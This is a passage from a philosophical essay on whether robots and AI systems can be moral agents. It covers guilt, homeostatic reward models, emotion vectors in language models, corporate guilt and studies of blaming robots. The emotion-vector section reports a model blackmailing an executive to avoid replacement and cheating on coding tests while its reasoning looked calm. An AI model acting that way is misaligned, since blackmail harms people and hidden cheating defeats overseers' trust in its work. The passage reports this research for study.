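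This comes closer to Rodogno's emotional condition than self-preservation does, but the account of shame is thin. Balkenius and colleagues treat shame as the expectation of social punishment, such as scorn, and in their model relief follows when a feared event does not happen. On this account, the nurse who could not be bothered to telephone would feel only relief on learning that the daughter would never find out, yet many people in her position would still feel guilty. A nurse with an unfair manager may also expect blame for something that was not her fault. To master the concept of wrongness in Rodogno's sense, a robot would have to distinguish the punishment it expects from the punishment it deserves. Balkenius and colleagues want the robot to internalise other agents' reactions and use them in its decisions, which might bring it closer to guilt, but they don't show that it would learn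 this distinction.

### How an artificial need works

Engineers can already build a simple need into a learning program. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. The designer usually decides what earns a reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) instead define rewards by what the body needs.

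They start from a set point, the level at which the body should keep some quantity such as energy. The *drive* is the distance between the body's current state and the set point, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

Here β is a constant that sets the scale. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains that the same definition covers several needs at once. Each need is one dimension of a space, the body's state is a point in that space, and the drive is the distance from that point to the desired one. Keramati and Gutkin prove that a program that seeks such rewards is in effect keeping its body stable.

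The following example uses settings from one of Yoshida and Man's simulations. The set point for energy is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, β is 100, and a meal adds 0.1. The example ignores the small amount of energy the agent uses at every step. A hungry agent with an energy level of −0.5 has a drive of 0.25. A meal brings it to −0.4, where the drive is 0.16, so the reward is 100 × (0.25 − 0.16) = 9. For an agent at −0.1, the same meal reduces the drive from 0.01 to 0 and gives a reward of only 1. An agent at 0 would overshoot to 0.1 and receive a reward of −1. The agent can therefore learn to eat when it is hungry and stop when it is full, without a rule about when to eat.

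To make the agent respond to a partner's needs as well, Yoshida and Man add half the partner's drive to its own:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Suppose the agent is at −0.1, its partner is at −0.5, and there is one meal. Eating it earns the agent 1, as before. Giving it away reduces the partner's drive by 0.09, and half of that reduction counts toward the agent's reward, so the agent earns 100 × 0.045 = 4.5. Without the added term, giving would earn it nothing. If both were at −0.5, eating would earn 9 and giving 4.5, so at that step the agent would do better to feed itself.

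The added term resembles Churchland's step from "me" to "me and mine". In her account evolution made the change, whereas here the programmers did.

### Seeing a need and sharing it

Yoshida and Man used this formula to study when one agent would help another. They based their first simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, had food and could eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which had no other way to get any. Each agent's energy was high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy had a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low, and the run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps.

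The study compared four versions of the Possessor. Cognitive empathy let the Possessor see the Partner's energy level, and affective empathy made the Partner's drive count towards the Possessor's own.

| Version | Sees the Partner's energy | Shares the Partner's drive | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely gave food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely gave food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Gave food often, without knowing when the Partner needed it |
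| Full | Yes | Yes | Gave food mostly when the Partner's energy was low |

Two simulations with moving agents gave similar results. In one, an agent could not move if its energy fell too low, and agents that shared each other's drives learned to fetch food for a stranded partner.

In these experiments the Possessor received exact information about the Partner's state. In a follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), the Possessor had to infer that state from outward signs. Each agent's energy level produced a visible expression by the same rule. The Possessor learned what its own expressions meant and used this to interpret the Partner's. Possessors that could read the Partner's need but did not share it kept both agents alive for only about 300 to 370 steps on average. Those that shared the need lasted about 2,150 steps, and the best of those that did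 both lasted about 2,800.

Yoshida and Man conclude that perceiving a partner's need does not by itself lead to helping. This result gives little support to Aaltola's view that moral agency requires affective empathy, because the experiment could hardly have turned out otherwise. The cognitive Possessor's reward did not depend on the Partner's welfare, and Yoshida and Man's analysis of the first simulation shows that eating was always best for the Possessor's own energy. Both sides of the debate about robots already accept that no one acts on information without a motive.

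The added term also doesn't have to represent a shared feeling, because a robot that simply wanted its partner to be well fed could follow the same formula. The results therefore fit Semler's agent, which wants others to be well off but feels nothing, just as well as they fit an agent that suffers when its partner does.

In the follow-up, the Possessor gets a reward when the Partner *appears* less hungry, and only food can change that appearance in the simulation. A care robot built on the same principle could reduce its share of an old man's distress by sedating him until he stopped grimacing. Sharing his distress would not be enough for the robot to understand why that was wrong.

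### Emotion concepts inside language models

Unlike Yoshida and Man's agents, which have needs but no concept of guilt, language models do have the concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotion concepts inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, including "guilty", "ashamed", "remorseful" and "resentful". For each word, the model wrote stories on 100 topics about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on these stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, which is a pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion.

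The vectors responded to a text's meaning as well as its wording. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, even though little else in the message changed.

To test whether the vectors affected behaviour, the team strengthened or weakened them while the model worked, a method called steering. In one test, the model played a company's email assistant and learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. This rose to 72 per cent when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector and fell to zero when they strengthened "calm". Weakening the "nervous" vector also led to more blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. On programming tasks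 that it could not complete honestly, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time with "desperate" strongly suppressed and about 70 per cent with it strongly increased.

Other researchers have found similar representations. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that they are consistent across datasets and languages. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a model towards joy or anger changed the tone of its writing as intended, according to three raters who did not know which text was which, though steering towards anger made the text incoherent. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering changed behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Hardly anyone thinks a model with 124 million parameters feels anything,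 so finding these representations in a much larger model is weak evidence that the larger model has feelings.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat as a person influenced by an emotion would, and that internal representations of emotion concepts cause this behavior. They draw no conclusion about whether Claude has experiences.

They also describe two differences from human emotion that bear on guilt. People feel guilty about things they themselves did, but the model uses the same vectors for itself, the user and characters in stories. Guilt can also last for years, whereas these vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The team looked for a lasting emotional state specific to one character and found no convincing sign of one. However, the model can attend to earlier parts of a conversation, so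 it may be able to recover an emotion when relevant without keeping it active.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the vectors represent concepts of emotions, not emotions themselves. When a person is afraid, her attention narrows, she decides faster and her body prepares to act. Goldenberg and Gross think Claude's vectors change what it writes but don't reorganise how it works in this way. They don't think emotion requires a body or conscious feeling. They argue that a frightened crowd can have a collective emotion, and that a language model could have emotions too if its representations produced lasting changes in attention, speed and readiness to respond.

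They may underestimate what Anthropic found. Without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model kept failing its programming tests, and steering with this vector made the model more likely to cheat. That looks like at least a small change in motivation, though it is still far from guilt. If guilt matters because of the behaviour it produces, researchers could strengthen the "guilty" vector after a model has cheated and see whether it admits this and repairs the damage. They would also have to check that it does not confess to things it has not done.

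Zare thinks that neither bodily needs nor emotion vectors would give a machine a character of its own. The machine would also need a continuing history and a model of itself that tied this history to lasting values. A log of past events would not be enough. A care robot might retrieve the record of a broken promise when asked, yet treat its next promise no differently, whereas a person who regrets breaking a promise usually takes the next one more seriously.

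### Whether appearances are enough

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2010 that robots might be able to take part in moral life without real emotions. He accepted that the robots of the time had no consciousness, mental states or feelings, and doubted that anyone could ever establish whether a robot had them. He thought that robots which merely followed rules would be "psychopathic" and dangerous, but that future robots might learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He called these robots "quasi-moral" and found them less troubling than they might seem, because human morality relies on appearances too. The daughter cannot look inside the nurse's mind, so it is normally enough for her that the nurse looks and sounds sorry.

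The obvious objection is that such robots would deceive people. The daughter accepts the nurse's apology partly because people who look that sorry usually are. If the care home's robot looks just as sorry because its makers found that this calms families, the daughter is relying on a connection between looking sorry and being sorry that does not exist in the robot. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) warns that attributing human emotions to language models can lead to "misplaced trust or over-attachment".

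The care home could avoid the deception by telling the daughter that the robot feels nothing. Some of the benefit might remain, since people cry at films they know are fiction. But an apology is supposed to show that the speaker now rejects what she did, and the daughter would have been told that the robot felt no regret. Coeckelbergh could reply that the daughter cannot be certain the nurse feels regret either, but she has good evidence, because the nurse is human, like her, and has probably felt regret before.

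A robot's manner can also mislead people about how it will behave, whether or not it feels anything. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. Anthropic suggests that training a model not to express emotions could teach it to hide the underlying states rather than remove them. So even someone concerned only with a robot's behavior has reason to examine its internal states.

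Coeckelbergh's proposal offers a way for people to live with robots that fail Rodogno's conditions. It does not refute Rodogno, since a quasi-moral robot is not supposed to be a full moral agent. A robot that met Rodogno's conditions would raise a different problem.

### What people would owe such a robot

Rodogno compares making a robot that met both conditions to bringing a human being into the world. Parents may not sell their child, or kill her when she becomes inconvenient. If Rodogno is right, the care home could hardly justify buying such a robot, or scrapping it when a better model came out. Its makers would also need a good reason to give it the capacity for guilt, since guilt is painful, and wanting somebody to blame when a resident fell would be a poor reason.

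The methods used to build a robot with needs could also be morally wrong. Yoshida and Man's agents learned through repeated runs, many of which ended because one of the agents had gone without food for too long. This is harmless if such tiny programs feel nothing, which seems safe to assume. Training a robot in the same way would be appalling if it could suffer from hunger. Developers would therefore have to consider what they owed the robot before they knew whether it could suffer.

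Rodogno's comparison between building a robot and having a child assumes that the robot would resemble humans both as an agent and as a being with interests. According to two recent papers, a robot could have one of these features without the other. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI has even basic agency, because it pursues objectives set by others. But they allow that a future system might be a limited moral agent without being conscious. Since they hold that only conscious beings can be moral patients, such a system would be an agent but not a patient, and Rodogno's comparison would not apply to it. Semler also takes this possibility seriously.

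Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, also separate moral standing from sentience, but they reach almost the opposite conclusion about what people would owe machines. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a person counts as a full and equal member of society if she has two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires sentience. They don't think current AI systems have these powers or that future ones will acquire them by accident, but they think it may soon be possible to design systems that have them. In their view, such a system would be a person with valid claims of its own, even if it had never felt anything.

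They consider four responses to this possibility:

- **Revise:** add sentience to Rawls's conditions, so that these systems do not qualify.
- **Reject:** give up Rawls's idea of a person, because it leads to this result.
- **Extend:** give artificial persons the same rights and responsibilities as humans.
- **Rethink:** accept them as persons, but work out afresh what humans and artificial persons would owe one another.

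They tentatively prefer the last. Artificial persons might differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time, in what they need to keep existing and in why they cooperate, so the same rights could suit them poorly. For instance, a right not to be switched off might matter much less to a being that its makers could restart a year later without loss.

If the care home had a robot with a sense of justice and plans of its own but no feelings, Formosa and colleagues would say the home could scrap it without wronging it. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would say that the robot had a claim to be heard first.

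## Moral agency without feeling

The limited moral agents that Formosa and colleagues allow for and the artificial persons of Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could lack feelings. A sceptic will ask what would make such a system a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, redefine moral agency so that it does not require a mind. Semler keeps the usual requirements and argues that a being could meet all of them without feeling anything.

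### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders defend what they call "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable but need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. A system is *interactive* if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, *autonomous* if it can change its state without a stimulus, and *adaptable* if it can change the rules by which its state changes.

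*The Ethics of Information* (Floridi, 2013) presents a later version of the argument, with the example of a hospital thermostat that monitors the patients as well as the air. The thermostat is interactive because it takes readings and controls the heater. Floridi would count it as an agent if it also had some autonomy and could regulate its own criteria. For example, it might start to warm the ward at five every morning, whether or not any reading has changed, then revise this rule and start at four after a week in which the patients were still cold at breakfast.

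Whether a system has these properties depends on which of its features an observer takes into account. Floridi and Sanders call this set of features a *level of abstraction*. A nurse who observes only the readings and the heater sees the thermostat change its rule. An engineer who reads its program sees a fixed procedure replace one stored number with another. At the engineer's level, the thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent.

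Floridi illustrates this with MENACE, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. An operator draws a bead at random to choose each move. After a defeat the operator removes a bead for every move MENACE made, and after a win adds several, so that eventually MENACE never loses. Someone who watches a series of games sees MENACE learn, while someone who looks inside the boxes sees only the number of beads changing according to fixed instructions.

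On Floridi's account, a machine could stop being an agent because somebody had read its code, which seems odd. He replies that people always choose a level of abstraction for a reason, and must justify that reason. He adds that if tracing a machine's behaviour to its designer ruled it out as a moral agent, neuroscience might one day show that there are no human moral agents either. This second point is a good answer to anyone who dismisses robots simply because they follow a program.

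### Good and evil thermostats

Floridi counts an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. To judge whether the agent is good, people choose a formula, the *threshold function*, which turns the observed features into a single number, and agree on a *tolerance*. The agent is good as long as the number stays within the tolerance. For the thermostat, the number is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being.

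As a simplified example with invented figures, take a ward with two patients and measure their well-being only by body temperature. The desired temperature is 37 °C and the tolerance is 0.5:

distance = √((first patient's temperature − 37)² + (second patient's temperature − 37)²)

If the patients are at 36.8 and 37.3 degrees, the distance is 0.36 and the thermostat is morally good. If the ward cools overnight and their temperatures fall to 36.4 and 36.6, the distance is 0.72. The thermostat is then morally evil by the definition Floridi and Sanders gave in 2004, because a single action that violates the threshold is enough.

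The distance would be just as large if a visitor had propped a window open. People would ask whether a nurse in charge of the heating had an excuse, but the formula includes an excuse only if someone adds it as another observed feature. Floridi also says that people use ethical judgement to set the tolerance. People therefore decide that half a degree matters, much as Winfield's team decided which outcomes counted as bad for their rescue robot.

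Floridi supports the definition with a kind of Turing test. Two agents, H and W, are treating patients, and an observer can see that both respond to what happens, act on their own initiative and learn from earlier treatments. H kills one patient and W cures another. One agent is a human and the other is a program, and he thinks an observer who cannot tell which is which should accept both as moral agents. But a detective who cannot tell from the scene whether a death was murder or an accident still assumes there is a difference, and looks for more evidence, including evidence of what the suspect meant to do.

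### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi argues that a program can be accountable for an evil, as its source, without having the intentional states that responsibility requires. This is his reply to the objection that a moral agent must be responsible for what it does. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. Oedipus did his best not to kill his father, so in Floridi's view he was not responsible for the killing, but he was still its source. Search-and-rescue dogs are likewise a source of good because they save lives, although the search is a game to them. People can therefore identify a source of good or evil without deciding whether it deserves praise or blame, and they can modify, disconnect or delete a harmful program.

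This category is useful for programs that adapt, which belong somewhere between a hurricane and the nurse. A hurricane also does harm, but it does not learn and nobody can retrain it. However, sceptics who deny that robots are moral agents usually mean that robots cannot be responsible, so they can accept everything Floridi says about accountability. Oedipus is also a poor comparison for a thermostat, because he has an excuse only as the kind of being who normally needs one.

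Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, goes further and argues that a machine could be morally responsible even if nobody could punish it. Tollon rejects the demand for inner states because nobody can directly observe them, even in other people (the problem of other minds). This is a reason to be unsure who has such states, but it does not show that they are irrelevant to responsibility.

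### Acting without feeling

Semler sets a much higher standard for moral agency than Floridi and Sanders do, requiring that an agent be able to act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. Semler argues, against Rodogno, that a being without feelings could possess moral concepts and, against Véliz, that it could understand morality. But Semler also has to show that such a being could act intentionally.

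On the standard theory, something a person does is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything, and she may never think about it. Intentions need not feel like anything either, if having one mostly means having a plan.

Desires are harder to explain without feeling, because wanting something often involves a feeling. In Semler's example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she wants to write on the whiteboard to share her knowledge. She need not feel either desire. Semler admits that asking what each desire is for may eventually lead to a feeling of fulfilment. But Thea does not have this feeling while she is looking for the marker, so it is doubtful that the feeling is part of her desire.

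All the people in these examples have feelings at other times. A sceptic could say that Thea's desire for the marker counts as a desire only because it ultimately serves something she can feel strongly about, and that a being that felt nothing would have no such thing. Semler can answer with the popular view that a state is a desire because of its role in producing action. On that view, a robot that keeps searching for a marker until it finds one may well want a marker. To resist this, the sceptic needs a theory that ties desire to pleasure, and Semler thinks such theories confuse a desire with the pleasure of satisfying it.

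This argument is about what is possible. In a January 2025 doctoral thesis, Semler denies that existing AI systems can act intentionally, arguing that language models and reinforcement learning systems have no mental states on either of two leading theories. On one of these theories, anything that behaves in the appropriate patterns has beliefs, so a later system that behaved more coherently might qualify.

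### Being moved by reasons

Véliz holds that an agent must feel the pull of a reason to respond to it. Semler replies that people sometimes decide without feeling any pull, or against a strong one. For example, an examiner may feel sorry for a likeable student and still give the mark the answers deserve.

Semler imagines a woman who has always adjusted her moral decisions to the circumstances. If we learned that no feeling had ever influenced those decisions, Semler thinks we would not say she had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also interfere with moral decisions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because the weapons do not feel fear or frustration.

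A sceptic could say that the examiner overcomes her pity only because she has another feeling, such as a dislike of unfairness. An unfeeling agent might recognise every relevant reason and still have no motive to act on them. People often help others because it feels good, or because they would feel guilty if they did not. Semler answers that if such feelings were the only possible motive, a version of psychological egoism would be true, in which everyone always acts for their own pleasure. Most philosophers reject this theory, since people sometimes help simply because it is right or because somebody needs help.

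That argument leaves out the difference between acting from a feeling and acting in order to have one. A mother who gets up at night because her son is crying need not be trying to make herself feel better, so egoism is wrong about her motive. But her concern for him may still be a feeling, and it may be what gets her out of bed. The sceptic can therefore reject egoism as firmly as Semler does and still think that moral motivation requires feeling.

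Semler also has a better reply: an unfeeling agent could simply desire that other people be well off. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own. Semler accepts that such an agent would not care about people in the sense of being moved by imagining how they feel, and that something else would have to motivate it. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents are a very simple example, because half of the partner's need counted towards their own reward. An old man in a care home might not mind whether the robot felt anything when it desired his welfare, but he would mind if it actually desired only that he stop grimacing.

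Semler claims that the burden of proof has shifted to those who think consciousness is necessary for moral agency, who must explain which of the four requirements an unfeeling robot would fail or name a further one. Semler does not claim to have proved that an unfeeling moral agent is possible. No such being exists, and Semler suggests that supporters of emotion-based theories of responsibility, such as Strawson's, might welcome the argument as a reason to hold those theories.

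### Whether a company can feel guilty

The most obvious further requirement is the capacity for guilt. Companies are a test case for this requirement because they apologise without having feelings of their own. If a company cut the night staff at a care home it owns, and an old man then lay on the floor until morning, his daughter might well be furious with the company as well as its managers.

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, argue that if companies can have beliefs and desires of their own, they can also have something close enough to guilt. They note that a company can pursue goals its employees do not share, because at work they follow its policies whatever they privately think. In their view, guilt contributes to moral agency by making a wrong matter to the wrongdoer directly, not only because of possible punishment, and by keeping the wrongdoer's attention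 on the harm when other concerns compete with it. They think a company's policies and procedures can do both.

Björnsson and Hess use the example of Acme, an invented chemical company whose competitor accuses it of polluting a river. A quick internal investigation supports the charge, and the board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the production line and hires a consultant to find out what went wrong. It gives money to environmental causes and begins the expensive work of assessing the damage so that it can clean up. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false. Later the consultant finds that the competitor polluted the river itself, and Acme withdraws its apologies and considers how to retaliate. Björnsson and Hess treat this reaction as the corporate equivalent of indignation.

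A company might apologise only to protect its reputation, but Björnsson and Hess reply that Acme may have a settled policy of apologising and paying compensation when it is at fault, which its staff apply without asking whether doing so benefits the company. The policy may have begun as a way to protect Acme's image, but human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful to those who felt it.

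Another worry is that guilt is painful, and that an angry victim wants it to be. Björnsson and Hess deny that moral agency requires guilt to be painful. They add that a company trying to change its values will come into conflict with its own habits and earlier commitments, and has reason to avoid this disruption much as people avoid pain. This comparison is not very convincing, because the daughter would probably not feel that the company had answered her anger if she learned that its reorganisation had been difficult.

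In a debate about robots, the most serious objection is that companies have members who feel. Björnsson and Hess suggest that Acme could give more authority to people with a good practical understanding of guilt, and those people presumably gained much of that understanding by feeling guilty. LeBar (2019) points out that Björnsson and Hess set out to show that the collective itself, not just its members, has the properties of a moral agent. They can reply that Acme's position on the river is its own, since it guides what employees do even when they disagree with it. But a company can have its own position and still depend on its employees' feelings to understand what it has done.

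A company whose directors and staff were all unfeeling programs would be a better test, but anyone who doubts that one robot could be a moral agent will also doubt that a company of robots could be one. Existing companies show that an organisation can admit a wrong, make amends and change its ways when nobody in it feels guilty about that wrong, but not that it could do so if nobody in it had ever felt guilty about anything. This is partly why Semler does not rely on companies.

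Björnsson and Hess also acknowledge that if describing guilt by what it does implies that a chemical company can have guilt, some readers will conclude that the description leaves out something essential.

### Duties without blame

Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, finds a paradox in the way people treat companies. A company can act in a blameworthy way, but it lacks the capacities needed to be the target of angry blame. Shoemaker resolves the paradox by accepting that there is more than one kind of responsibility.

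Semler's thesis distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. *Deontic* moral agents can do wrong, in the sense that their actions can violate a moral requirement, while *responsible* moral agents can also be responsible for what they do. An agent might be deontic without being responsible, but Semler concludes that current AI systems are neither.

An unfeeling robot might be bound by duties without being a fit target of blame. Such a robot might see an old man losing his balance, understand that a fall would injure him, and be able to treat that as a reason to catch him, yet let him fall because it gives too much weight to saving its battery. If having a duty requires only the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, the robot has a duty to catch him and fails in it. A thermostat has no duty to keep a hospital ward warm, even though that is its function, because it cannot recognise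 the patients' discomfort as a reason to do so.

Whether the daughter could blame the robot depends on what blame is. She could judge that it acted wrongly, ask it to explain itself and demand that it do better, and the robot could respond to all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes finding out who was at fault for an accident from working out what someone ought to do in future, and an unfeeling robot could clearly take part in the second. But if her blame is a form of anger that only remorse can answer, and remorse has to be felt, the robot could not answer it. It would be in the position Shoemaker describes for companies. Björnsson and Hess would disagree, because they think an agent is a proper target of indignation if it has the right motives and pays attention to the right things.

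Under the definition that requires both acting for moral reasons and being responsible, a robot that had duties but was not open to angry blame would be only partly a moral agent. It would still be much more than a tool, since people could reason with it about what it owed them. Strawson's followers have grounds to reject even this middle position. He identified making a moral demand with being prone to resentment, so they can argue that if resenting the robot makes no sense, neither does demanding anything of it. Defenders of the middle position have to show that people can hold someone to a duty without being prone to resentment. A manager who calmly tells a care worker that she should have used the hoist seems to do this, but Strawson could reply that the manager would be indignant if the care worker shrugged.

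## Holding robots responsible

Sceptics such as Rodogno treat the way people hold one another responsible as the test of who can be a moral agent. But this practice changes. In 1457 a court at Savigny, in Burgundy, sentenced a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy, and no European court would do that now. If people once held a pig responsible and later stopped, they might one day start holding robots responsible.

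### Moral standing as a relation

Some philosophers think a robot could acquire moral standing, as an agent or a patient, only through its relations with people. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) summarizes the usual argument for granting something moral standing: it has some property, such as consciousness, and anything with that property has a certain moral status, so it has that status. He doubts the first premise because nobody can observe another being's inner states directly, so nobody can be certain that a robot has the property. He doubts the second because there is no definitive list of the properties that matter.

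Coeckelbergh adds that the usual argument makes ordinary behaviour look irrational. Elderly people who live with Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, may know it is a machine, yet they stroke it, talk to it and take care not to drop it. He prefers to start from these encounters, and holds that moral status arises from people's relations with a particular robot and depends on how it appears to them.

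David Gunkel, who wrote *The Machine Question*, also wants to replace properties with relations. He and Coeckelbergh both draw on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that ethics begins when one person faces another and feels called on to respond. Levinas had only humans in mind, but Coeckelbergh leaves open whether a robot could have a "face" in this sense. Coeckelbergh accepts that some ways of treating robots may be better than others, but thinks people have to judge this in particular situations.

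Coeckelbergh's idea that human morality relies on appearances also applies to responsibility. According to Gogoshin, Coeckelbergh held in a 2009 paper that people should attribute agency and responsibility to robots based on how the robots appear and perform, as people already do with one another. On this view, if everyone in a care home held its robot responsible for an old man's fall, no hidden fact about the robot could show that they were wrong.

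A recent version of the relational view concerns moral patients. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, argue that nobody can verify whether an AI system is conscious, so regulators should assess the relationships people form with it. They cite a Harvard Business School study which found that users' mental health suffered when the company behind Replika, a companion app, changed the app's personality. This finding is a good reason to assess such relationships, but the company could owe its users something without owing the app anything. Similarly, the old man's daughter may need somebody to answer for his fall, and this may give the care home a duty to her without making the robot responsible.

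### Whether everyone could be wrong

The court at Savigny was presumably wrong about the sow, and would have been wrong even if everyone in Burgundy had agreed with the verdict. In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2013) defends the realist view that a whole society can be wrong about a robot in the same way. He compares asking whether a robot is conscious to asking whether a distant planet has life. Scientists may disagree about how to find out, but the answer doesn't depend on what they decide. He also imagines a conference of future robots where some delegates argue that there is no fact of the matter about whether humans are conscious, while most humans listening would be sure that there is.

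Torrance worries that people might wrongly believe that millions of robots can suffer and give them resources that humans need, or wrongly believe that robots cannot suffer and treat them with great cruelty. He sees a similar danger in misjudging robots' agency. Like Véliz, he thinks that blaming robots could hide the faults of the people behind them, but he adds that blaming robots too little could make people answer for things that were really the robots' doing.

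This is a good reply to Coeckelbergh's first doubt, because a robot's appearance shouldn't settle the matter just because its inner states are difficult to check. Torrance lists eleven kinds of evidence that investigators could use, including brain-like structure, a childhood of some kind and signs of needs and emotions. Fluent behaviour in company is only one of them. He has less to offer against the second doubt, because even if there is a fact about whether a robot feels anything, it doesn't follow that feeling is what makes a being answerable for its actions. Torrance is mainly concerned with moral patients, for whom it is much easier to see why the capacity to suffer matters.

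He also points out that bodies, evolution and the capacity for happiness and misery shape social life. Rodogno could use this point in his own reply to the relational view. A parliament could make robots legally liable, but it could not make the daughter resent one, because her resentment depends on a psychology that she didn't choose and can't change at will. If Strawson is right that holding people responsible consists largely in attitudes such as resentment, then a society that merely declared robots responsible would have changed its laws and vocabulary without changing its practice of holding others responsible.

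This reply has a problem because people sometimes can't help seeing minds in machines either. If they came to resent robots as readily as they resent one another, human psychology would no longer exclude robots. Rodogno would then have to use his claim about when emotions are warranted to argue that this resentment was natural but did not fit its object.

### How people blame robots

In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues gave forty students a reason to be angry with a humanoid robot called Robovie. The robot showed each student round a room and chatted with them. The student then played a game with a $20 prize for finding seven items in a short time. The game was so easy that everyone found at least seven, but Robovie, secretly controlled by the researchers, insisted that the student had found only five.

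The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay on military robots, describes the results. Many students became visibly annoyed and argued with Robovie, and 71 per cent thought it was operating entirely on its own. Afterwards, 65 per cent held it accountable to some degree. None would have held a vending machine accountable, and most would have held a human fully accountable.

People can blame a robot, at least a little, after knowing it only briefly. The students' arguments with Robovie are weaker evidence of this than their later answers, because anyone who wanted the $20 had a reason to argue with any scorekeeper.

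Bertram Malle and colleagues used an imaginary case in *AI in the Sky* (2019), asking people to judge a decision about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that might kill a child. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Seventy-two per cent of respondents were comfortable judging the AI morally, but only 51 per cent were comfortable judging the drone. Those who judged the machines thought the machines ought to do the same thing as the pilot, and over 80 per cent favoured launching the missile. But people blamed the pilot and the machines differently. Malle and colleagues suggest that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify his choice, and were less ready to see a machine that way.

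In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues report two studies of attitudes to punishment, with 3,559 participants. People wanted to punish automated agents that caused harm, even though they didn't attribute mental states to them. They also thought the punishment would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution, and they were unwilling to let the machines own assets, though a machine without assets could hardly pay a fine.

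A sceptic could compare this to kicking a car that won't start, which expresses real anger without implying that the car deserves it. Coeckelbergh could answer that a practice would look just as confused while it was changing. A later paper by Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), gives some support to both views. In three studies with 1,153 participants, people blamed designers and users more when they thought an AI system's behaviour was more harmful or less fair, but these judgements had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system itself. If people resented machines as they resent one another, we would expect them to blame a machine more for a worse wrong. Blame of the system did depend on whether participants thought that blaming a machine was a suitable response at all, and if that opinion changed, blame might change too.

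### Robots that keep the rules

If people's reactions are this unsettled, it might be better to ask what place robots *should* have, as Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe proposed in 2020. As Gogoshin reports, they divide the debate into a standard approach, concerned with whether robots have the features of human moral agents, and a functionalist one, concerned with whether robots can do what moral agents do. They think the two sides are hopelessly at odds, and want philosophers to ask instead which machines should be included in practices that normally assume moral agency, and to what extent.

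Care homes can't wait for philosophers to agree, and they could use this approach now. A home might let a robot make promises to families and explain why it broke one, but not let the robot's apology replace the manager's. One reason not to let a robot answer for a resident's death is that it may be incapable of answering for anything. To weigh that reason, people still have to ask the old question of what answering for something requires.

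Gogoshin's proposal is more definite and, like Strawson's account, starts from what people actually do. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend resents him. Gogoshin argues that breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the resentment isn't what made it wrong. But the resentment hurts, which gives the man a selfish reason to keep his next promise. In Gogoshin's view, praise and blame work mostly in this way, training people to behave well, and can do little to make them act for the right reasons.

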